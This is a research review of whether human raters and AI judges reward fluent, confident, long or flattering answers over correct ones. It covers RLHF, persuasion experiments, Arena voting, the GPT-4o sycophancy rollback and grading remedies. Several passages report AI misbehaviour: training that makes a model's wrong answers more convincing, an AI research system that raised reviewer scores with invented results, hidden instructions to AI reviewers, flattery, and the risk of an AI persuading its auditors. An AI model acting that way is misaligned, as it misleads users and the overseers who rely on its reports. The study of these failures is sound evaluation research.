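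The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86% to 88% of cases as insufficient. The reward models weren't given the passages. So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't tell whether an answer was right, but they could still reward an argument for sounding good. In the critics' re-run, the trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

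They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To find out which change mattered, they shortened the passage again and hid it from the reward model, but kept the other changes. The model then learned little beyond guessing, so the full passage seems to account for most of the improvement in accuracy. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as reward rose. This no longer happened, even without the full passage, so the newer model or the new prompts must have stopped it.

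According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information to imitate human evaluation. This reply has some merit, since a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed and raters had three. But the time limit is a reason to withhold the passage from the reward model, not from the model that has to answer the question. The original paper also didn't mention either restriction, and described its training as standard practice.

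The critics didn't repeat the human study, so the rise in rater error still holds for the models that Wen's group trained, though it's unclear how often normal training would produce such models. The experiment is best read as showing that training on approval makes a model's mistakes more convincing, even to people who took no part in the training, when the model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the model can find the right answer and the reward does make that distinction, the same kind of training can make the model more accurate.

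Developers can easily avoid cutting a passage short, but they will have more trouble avoiding questions that are too hard for both the model and its raters. The original result may be a fair guide to those questions.

The programming result has held up better, partly because the critics tested it less. They found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They didn't retrain the programming model, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain without these limits. The result also depends on only ten raters and on a reward that the researchers designed to resemble how those raters checked programs.

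### Models told to persuade

None of these experiments found a model tailoring its answers to a rater without being told to. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers instruct a model to change people's minds. Those experiments test what a model can do when asked, so they don't show what it would do to a rater unprompted.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after. Giving the model personal information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view, added only 0.43 points to its effect on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better, moving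 opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

So a model may need little information about its rater, because an approach that works on most people is more effective than one fitted to the individual. But the personal information in these experiments was fairly crude, and information about how a particular rater checks programs might be much more useful.

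Hackenburg and colleagues also had 466,769 of the models' factual claims checked. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but this doesn't mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. The more persuasive methods also tended to produce more claims. One model made over 25 in a typical conversation when told to supply information, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. A model making that many claims for one side may run out of accurate ones, but this is a guess.

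The researchers also trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. The AI then wrote at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points for open models and by about 0.6 for commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. The open models' replies also contained more factual claims. Selecting replies this way can therefore make text more persuasive even when nobody specifies a technique, though the gain for commercial models was small.

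In a more recent set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues in advance. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of them came back after two long practice sessions with the same AI, it still shifted opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

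The AI's lead over the experts disappeared when the researchers held it to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words that took about a minute and a half to arrive. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say. This is a concern for rating work because a person with a few minutes to compare two long answers can't check much of either. The researchers warn that a misaligned AI might use persuasion on the people who audit it.

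The same ability can persuade people of false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. They told the model to argue either for the theory or against it, and it could persuade people in either direction.

But changing someone's opinion is different from getting a good rating from them. Someone who changes their mind after hearing relevant, accurate evidence hasn't been fooled. Raters whose job is to look for errors may also be harder to sway than people having a conversation about politics, and these experiments didn't test people in that role.

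### Confident answers

Experiments on single style cues give more direct evidence about raters. In an early one, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to answer assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language, and asked paid online workers to mark the errors in the answers. The researchers also marked a sample of about 300 answers themselves to estimate how many factual errors there really were.

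| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers missed most of the errors in every style except the cautious one. They thought the assertive answers had the fewest errors and the cautious ones the most, but the researchers found far more errors in the assertive answers. Complex language made little difference to the workers' estimates, which is consistent with the mild dislike of jargon people showed in paired tests.

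The researchers based their own figures on only about 60 answers per style, and they knew what they were looking for. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. But the gap between the two sets of figures for the assertive answers is too large for a few disputed cases to explain.

The workers' conditions probably explain much of it. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically made more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. In that time, a confident tone may be one of the few cues to an answer's accuracy that a worker can take in.

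Workers' general impression of an answer also affected their ratings of specific qualities, as it had in some of the lecture experiments. Hosking's group sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different question. Workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, even though being off topic does not make a statement false.

Assertiveness correlated at .68 with the overall quality scores that a different group of workers gave. People may reward assertiveness, or better answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. It is very preliminary, because the models differed in many other ways. The models are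 also old now, although the workers' habits may have changed less.

### Long explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, based on the explanation that came with it. The questions included trivia and hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Most participants couldn't have answered the multiple-choice questions without help.

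The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong that their explanations didn't convey.

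In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The longest had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). In signal detection terms, length shifted people's response bias but barely changed their sensitivity.

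People did read with some care. They were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", which is sensible if a model expresses doubt at the right times. They also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

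The experiment probably exaggerates how overconfident people are when they use AI models in everyday life. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who were used to more reliable answers had no way of knowing that. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations made participants more confident.

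### Fluency without training or intent

Most of these experiments used models already trained on human preferences, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of fluency alone. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which Steyvers's group used, may write reassuring explanations partly because raters liked such explanations.

The raters in Wen's experiment also judged answers that the models gave before RLHF, when they had learned only by imitating examples. The raters approved about 30% of the wrong programs, even though they had ten minutes for each and could run it. RLHF can't have caused these approvals, but some may have occurred because the bugs were hard to find rather than because the programs were fluent. The 41% and 47% approval rates for wrong reading answers are less informative, because a rater who guessed between two options would approve about half.

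*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) describes a test with 99 people in which one type of response included a deliberately false explanation. Participants' ratings of trust, usefulness and competence did not differ significantly between this type and the others, but many differences appeared when participants ranked the types against one another. A sample of this size could miss a moderate effect on the ratings, but the contrast suggests that people notice more when they compare answers, as they do for most preference data.

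Consumers may respond to AI text in a similar way. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a University of California, San Diego study in which people were more willing to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human one. The AI also gave false information 60% of the time when answering questions about the products, though that figure doesn't measure errors in the summaries. An AI summary might sell a product because it is more favorable, rather than more fluent. *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, argues that users take politeness, coherence and quick replies as signs of competence. This is a reasonable explanation of the results, but testing it would require a fluent and an awkward version of the same wrong answer, from a model that had never been trained on preferences.

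### Bullshit receptivity and trust in AI

People who find depth in empty sentences may also trust AI text too readily, but no published study seems to have tested this. If the link exists, a ten-item questionnaire could help developers identify such raters.

*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro and Veltri, 2025) introduces a questionnaire on trust in language models and compares the results with personality traits. People who trusted the models more tended to be more open to experience, more extraverted, more flexible in their thinking and less neurotic. Bullshit receptivity isn't among the traits listed. The link with flexible thinking is a small reason to doubt that trust in AI is simply a sign of poor reasoning. People can also trust a model in general without believing a particular wrong answer, and that trust may be justified if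 the model is usually right.

A proper test would measure whether receptive people are worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It would need both kinds of answer, because a correlation between receptivity and general trust could reflect response bias alone. The choice of receptivity scale matters too. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, people rate sentences from "Nonsense" to "A lot of sense". Judging whether a sentence means anything is closer to what a rater of AI answers has to do than judging whether it is profound.

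### Wrong answers and empty answers

Nearly all of these experiments are about wrong answers rather than empty ones. Anyone can find out that a program is wrong by running a test that it fails. More time, more knowledge or a search engine would have helped the raters in Wen's and Hosking's experiments, but wouldn't help someone judge "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", because it makes no claim to check.

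The two faults can also pull a model's writing in opposite directions. In the political experiments, the most persuasive models made many more specific, checkable claims than usual, which is nearly the opposite of pseudo-profound text. A model pushed to be persuasive might therefore become more specific and less accurate. But if raters only count errors, a model scores well by claiming as little as possible. The cautious answers in Hosking's experiment had the fewest factual errors partly because they contained less information.

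Liang and colleagues distinguish empty rhetoric from unverified claims, weasel words and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. They found that prompting a model to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. So a change that should make a model more accurate could also make its answers emptier, and a developer who measured only accuracy wouldn't notice.

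There is some overlap, however, because in each case the reader takes a feature of the writing as evidence of substance without checking whether the substance is there. The long explanations in Steyvers's experiment are probably the closest thing in these studies to empty writing. Most of the sentences had a clear meaning, but the extra words made readers more confident without helping them judge whether the answer was right.

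The experiments give good evidence that raters with little time approve wrong answers that sound right, and some evidence that training can make this worse. They give much less evidence on whether raters would reward an answer that contains no information. An experimenter could test that by removing the information from a useful answer, keeping its length and tone, and asking people to choose between the two versions. Bharadwaj's vague rewrites partly do this, but they also changed the wording.

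## Evidence from real reviews, examinations, prizes and user votes

Most experiments on judges use short texts that researchers wrote or altered. In ordinary life, judges assess whole works, such as exam answers, research papers or stories. A long work gives a careful judge more chances to notice that it lacks substance, but a hurried judge may notice only how professional it looks. Real cases can show which happens, but whole works differ in many ways at once, so most of the results have more than one explanation.

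### A legal examination with two sets of marks

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it have to pass an exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, take the 2025 exam. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a case about a rejected bid. The official committee marked the three judgments out of 100, with 90 points for substance and 10 for language. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the official criteria and a list of 12 points from the correct analysis.

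| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30), committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal provisions (30), GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Analysis of facts (30), committee | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Analysis of facts (30), GPT-4o | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Language (10), committee | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Language (10), GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total (100), committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total (100), GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |

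The pass mark was 50, so all three judgments failed with the committee but passed easily with GPT-4o. The committee found that Claude had cited articles of law that don't exist, and that GPT-4.1 had raised a problem that wasn't in the case.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o gave too much weight to style and length. The judgment GPT-4.1 wrote fits this explanation well. It looked so much like a real ruling that it made a good first impression even on the committee, who thought less of it after reading it carefully. The audiences of the Dr. Fox lecture may have stopped at a similar first impression, since they heard the talk only once and nobody asked them to check it.

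The committee found Bielik's judgment so terse that it was hard to understand, and said that it lacked legal terminology. If GPT-4o had been responding to polish, it should have marked this judgment well below the other two. Instead it gave Bielik the same mark for language as the others and a total only five points below the highest, while the committee's totals were up to 29 points apart. So GPT-4o seems to have marked all three judgments generously and been poor at telling them apart, including by style.

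GPT-4o overlooked some errors and hardly penalized at least one that it found. Bielik had relied on the third paragraph of Article 107, but the correct analysis used the second, under which the buyer should have asked the bidder for the missing documents. The committee thought that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue. GPT-4o noticed the wrong paragraph, but called it "a minor discrepancy" and took off two points out of 30. When grading GPT-4.1's judgment, GPT-4o commented mostly on section titles and long sentences. It didn't mention that the judgment gave the panel too many members, although the list of correct points covered this.

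Giving everyone extra points doesn't affect comparisons between answers, and GPT-4o ranked Bielik last, as the committee had. But in an exam with a fixed pass mark, 50 extra points let unqualified candidates through.

All three judgments were failures written by AI. Like most hoaxes, the study had no passing work for comparison, so nobody knows what mark GPT-4o would have given a candidate who deserved to pass. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, because legal restrictions on disclosing the questions ruled out blind marking. Its members said this hadn't influenced them, and that the work was far worse than what human candidates write.

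To find out whether fluent writing affected the marks, the researchers would need both the committee and the model to blind-mark good and bad answers from real candidates. They could then rewrite a sound judgment in clumsy Polish and a flawed one in fluent Polish. A grader that is only lenient would still rank the sound one higher. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do better with the same list of correct points.

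### Research proposals

Unlike a legal exam, a research proposal has no correct analysis to mark against, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used experts' preferences as the standard in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 questions about safety problems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

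The researchers shared one another's preferences 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone didn't increase agreement. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which others shared 68% of the time. Baig's group kept those in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. The group estimates that an experienced researcher would choose the preferred proposal in 77% of the 92 remaining pairs.

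The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it in 60% of pairs, and the worst in about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from guessing, and most of the others weren't. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance even though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents, so general ability doesn't seem to make a model good at this kind of judgment.

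A low score doesn't show that impressive writing misled the models, because the same model wrote all the proposals and they were probably about equally polished. Baig and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the order of the proposals, which changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and to a preference for proposals that answer the original question closely. The scoring guide had told both people and models not to concentrate on how closely a proposal answered that question.

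The second cause seems to have hurt Fable 5 badly. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If it was right on 60% of all 92 pairs, it got only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would get nine on average. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. The sample is small, but a score so far below chance suggests a consistent preference that the experts didn't share. The models seem to have judged how well a proposal answered its question, which is easy to see, instead of whether the research was worth doing. Style cues can mislead a judge in a similar way, although answering the question is usually a real merit.

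Baig's group calculated the human figure of 77% from researchers' scores, without giving people the same task as the models. For each proposal, the group took the score of a randomly chosen researcher who hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference set the standard, and checked which proposal in each pair had the higher score. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

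A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* questioned whether the judges had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The researchers could discuss and revise their judgments, but the models couldn't, and the human estimate uses the scores from after the discussions. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved consistently with more reasoning. A fairer comparison would let several copies of a model discuss and revise their judgments too.

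The experts might also be wrong, since some of their preferences in the 92 pairs may reflect the tastes of a small research community. Someone would have to carry out a sample of the proposals to see which ones produced useful results.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared projects that six models proposed from the literature up to 2025 with papers that people published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals below the human papers, and the gap was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success. A judge who goes by presentation would therefore underestimate the gap. These experts evidently didn't rely on presentation alone, perhaps because they had to rate expected success separately.

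The comparison somewhat favors people because their ideas come from published papers, which leave out projects that they abandoned or didn't think worth submitting. Proposals that human researchers wrote in 2025, including those that failed, would be a better match for the AI proposals.

### AI reviewers and research papers

AI reviews now contribute to real decisions about research. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review. It describes a large trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, and public manuscripts that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. It also cites experiments in which authors raised a manuscript's score by using repeated feedback from an AI reviewer. Authors usually can't do this with human reviewers, who would notice repeated submissions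 of the same paper.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research system that starts with a published paper and its code, looks for a way to improve on the method, runs experiments until the results beat the original, and writes a new paper. An AI reviewer called DeepReviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers by three earlier systems. But during development, the researchers observed that invented results improved an AI reviewer's score. They list "review-score hacking" among the risks of such systems.

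This observation makes the score of 5.75 harder to interpret, because either better research or more convincing fabrications could raise it. The researchers also checked the papers for fabricated content themselves and submitted them to Agents4Science, a conference for research done by AI. Both checks exposed important limitations that the score didn't reflect.

Still, an invented result differs from a style cue because, if true, it would be a good reason to raise the score. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can't know that it is false. Human reviewers accepted invented observations of dogs in Portland for the same reason. In other studies, AI reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers. This is good evidence that they trust what a paper reports, but weaker evidence that they are impressed by empty text.

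Comparing reviews of several versions of the same paper would help to separate these explanations. One version could include extra results that the researchers had obtained, another could include equally good results that they had made up, and a third could add the same amount of technical prose with no results. An AI reviewer that gave the real and invented results the same credit would need access to the code and data to tell them apart. If it also gave credit for the empty prose, that access wouldn't be enough. Human reviewers should see the same versions, because nobody knows whether they would do better.

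Wang and colleagues warn that if a rewritten paper scores higher with the same content, the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but the new version may simply be clearer. A higher score also doesn't show that a conference would have accepted the paper.

### Votes by users

Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Unlike the paid raters in most experiments, these users have real questions of their own and choose freely, but nobody checks whether they voted for the better answer.

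In 2024 three of the platform's researchers, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, tried to remove the influence of style from the ranking. They describe the method in *Does style matter?* The usual Bradley–Terry formula predicts each vote from the difference between two models' scores. They added terms for differences in style:

P(A beats B) = σ( W(A) − W(B) + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄ )

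Each z measures how far answer A exceeds answer B in one feature, relative to their combined total and expressed in standard deviations. Fitting the formula to the votes gives the models' scores and the weights β together. The table's last column shows how often an answer that is one standard deviation ahead in a given feature alone would beat an equally good model's answer.

| Feature | Weight | Expected share of votes |
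|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% |

Length matters far more than the other features. When the researchers left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. The adjustment also moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

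The votes aren't enough to establish that the adjusted ranking is the true one. A longer answer may win because it explains more, in which case the adjustment wrongly penalizes the model. Li and his colleagues acknowledge that length and quality may be correlated. The adjustment also covers only features that a program can count, so a model could still gain votes from a confident tone or by sounding profound. To measure the effect of length itself, Arena would have to randomly assign voters to see either the original answer or a padded version of it.

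A case from April 2025 suggests how much a developer can gain by tailoring its model's answers to voters. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimized for conversation, and it took second place on Arena's leaderboard. The public version came about 32nd. In a sample of contests that Arena published, many of the experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The two versions may also have differed in ability, so style may not explain the whole 30-place gap. Comparing their accuracy on the same questions with known answers would show how much of the lead was deserved.

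#### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Users' approval can also affect a model through training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains what went wrong. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believes this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

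This is the clearest public case of users' approval making a widely used model worse. It shows that approval can mislead training, which matters for any cue that people like, but it is not evidence that users reward text without meaning. Flattery is a different cue from false depth, because a user who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant has understood a clear message.

The thumbs-up reward may not have been the only cause of the flattery. The same update changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks several changes that had looked beneficial on their own may have combined to produce the flattery. Only OpenAI could settle this, by comparing two versions that differ only in whether they were trained with the new reward.

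The case also appears to conflict with the paired tests by Bharadwaj's group, in which people chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time. One likely reason is that those raters were judging replies to somebody else's question, and it is easy to see through praise for a stranger's opinion. ChatGPT users were rating praise for their own opinions. A rater's resistance to flattery in a test may therefore not predict much about how the same person votes in their own chats. An experiment could check this by having people rate flattering replies both to their own questions and to other people's.

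### Literary prizes and literary prose

In 2026 a dispute broke out over a Commonwealth prize story that some readers suspected was written by AI. Their suspicion doesn't establish who wrote it. If they are right, experienced judges chose a machine's fluent prose over the work of real writers, which might make the case a literary version of the Sokal hoax, except that Sokal revealed what he had done.

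People who recognize AI prose usually go by its habits, which models learned from human writers. Software that detects AI text also makes mistakes, which add up in a large competition. Suppose a prize attracts 5,000 stories, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector flags 90% of the AI stories and 1% of the human ones. It would flag 90 AI stories and 49 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged stories would be by human writers.

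Even proof that AI wrote a winning story wouldn't show that the judges had mistaken emptiness for depth, because the story might be good. The problem would then be a broken rule or a dishonest author rather than bad taste. A single win is also uninformative without the number of AI entries. If AI wrote a third of the entries and won one of five prizes, its share of the prizes would be smaller than its share of the entries.

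An organizer could learn much more from an openly planned contest that mixed known AI stories with human ones and hid the authors' names from the judges. The judges could also explain in plain words what they thought the most striking sentences meant. If they praised the same sentence but gave it unrelated meanings, that would be some evidence of false depth, although good fiction can be ambiguous too.

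The writer Scott Alexander has hypothesized that AI literary prose reads as it does because it consists of tricks that please untrained raters. This implies that readers with literary training should like such prose less than the general public does, and that models would write differently if editors had chosen between their stories. Heilig's view that GPT-5's prose was optimized for AI judges implies that AI judges should like it more than either group of people does.

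Two experiments are relevant to Alexander's hypothesis. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed non-experts poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The readers rated the imitations higher overall, which fits the idea that AI writing suits untrained taste. But the researchers think that readers liked the imitations because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for incoherence, which is nearly the opposite of being impressed by obscurity.

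The other experiment, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), compared expert readers with ordinary ones. Writers trained in creative writing imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and so did several AI models. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions, while ordinary readers had no consistent preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI versions.

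Alexander's hypothesis predicts this difference between the two groups of readers. But experts might dislike the usual AI style for reasons unrelated to how it arose, such as having seen too much of it. The further training shows that a model can write in ways experts like, so its usual style isn't the best it can do. It doesn't show that untrained raters taught the model its usual style. Testing that would require training one copy of a model on ordinary readers' choices between stories and another on editors' choices between the same stories.

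## Trials of ways to make judges harder to impress

A judge can become stricter without getting better at telling good answers from poor but impressive ones, so a trial of a remedy has to include both kinds. Researchers have tried several remedies on AI judges besides the worked examples and retraining described earlier, and fewer on people.

### Reference answers

An AI judge often has to decide whether an answer is right without seeing a correct one. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges working this way in three languages tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer to the prompt changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and where human verdicts were available, the changes generally agreed with them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*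 (2025) reports similar generosity in 12 judge models, whose ratings clustered near the top of the scale, apparently because most answers look strong when judged in isolation.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested judges on a subject where right answers are hard to recognize by how they sound. They took 755 questions about a type of solar cell and computed the answers from 45,441 experimental records. Six systems wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The table shows how two judges did. Kappa measures agreement with the true verdicts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

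| Judge and what it saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with retrieved passages | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the correct answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 |

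When Claude wasn't given the correct answer, its verdicts were right 84.9% of the time, but a judge that rejected everything would have been right 79.6% of the time. Qwen3-8B did much worse. One of the six systems answered from memory, and only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers and ranked it the best of the six.

When the prompt included the correct answer, the judge mostly had to check whether two numbers were close enough. Claude's near-perfect score therefore means only that it no longer had to rely on how plausible an answer seemed, not that it had become a better judge of science.

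Reference answers have drawbacks too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge graded answers to legal questions against the official ones. It accepted only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those that people considered right, some because they were less specific than the official answer. A judge may also fail to follow its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced reference answers with incorrect ones, and scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned in training. The same conflict could arise with a correct reference if the model's knowledge is out of date.

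A reference answer can do more harm than good when many different answers would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared giving a judge a reference answer with giving it the source that the answer being judged was supposed to be based on. For news summaries, a correct reference summary alone was no better than giving the judge neither, and adding one to the original article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. The judge may have treated differences from the reference as errors, though this is a guess.

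Judges did much better when they could see the source. On a collection of claims with known labels, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Access to the source made more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

One example is an answer that sounds careful but says almost nothing. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages didn't settle the question. A judge that was given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that they listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

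In the solar cell trial, by contrast, retrieved passages hardly helped Claude. Extra material helps a judge only if it bears on the claim being judged. Eight passages can include the price of an extension, but they aren't enough to confirm a median computed from hundreds of papers.

Kumar's group, which works at a company called Hosho, wrote down its predictions in advance. Only 32 of the 81 predictions it tested met the standard it had set, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

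The group also found that a poorly informed judge can make a system's work worse. In a test of following instructions, a system's answers first met 84% of the requirements. After the system revised them using comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, they met 70%. When the researchers told the system to revise without giving it any comments, its answers met 87%.

### Detailed rubrics

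A rubric lists what an answer should contain and how many marks each part is worth. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested which parts of a rubric matter, using 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and six inexpensive AI judges. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than between judges.

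For these questions, nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer. Reliability was essentially the same with the full rubric (0.880) as when Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer (0.888). When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7% of full marks.

Lin had no human marks, so these figures show whether the judges agreed, not whether they were right. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, which used two human marks for each of 570 students on a computer vision exam. Removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of marks changed the average error of one of Google's cheaper models by at most 0.12 points out of 35. When the reference solution was removed, the model went from marking 1.78 points too low on average to marking 3.30 points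 too high.

A judge that has a correct analysis can still pass bad work. GPT-4o had one when it passed all three failing Polish legal judgments. Checking a long legal argument against a list is harder than checking a program or a short answer.

Lin also included blank answer sheets, and the judges gave them zero every time. This is a sensible check, but a judge that is swayed by impressive writing could still pass it. A developer could add a fluent essay on the right subject that contains none of the required points. A judge that gave this essay half marks would not be fit to grade real answers, even if it always gave blank sheets zero.

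### Instructions to be strict

One way to correct a judge that is too generous is to tell it to be strict. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked an open model from OpenAI to rate explanations by four models, then added three lines to the prompt telling it to be harsh but fair. Its ratings fell and spread out more. For coherence, the four models had all averaged between 4.84 and 4.89 out of 5. Under the harsh prompt, three averaged 4.31 to 4.50, while the fourth, the judge model itself, dropped to 3.63. Overton had no human ratings, so the larger differences may reflect real flaws the judge had overlooked, or faults it found because it was told to be harsh.

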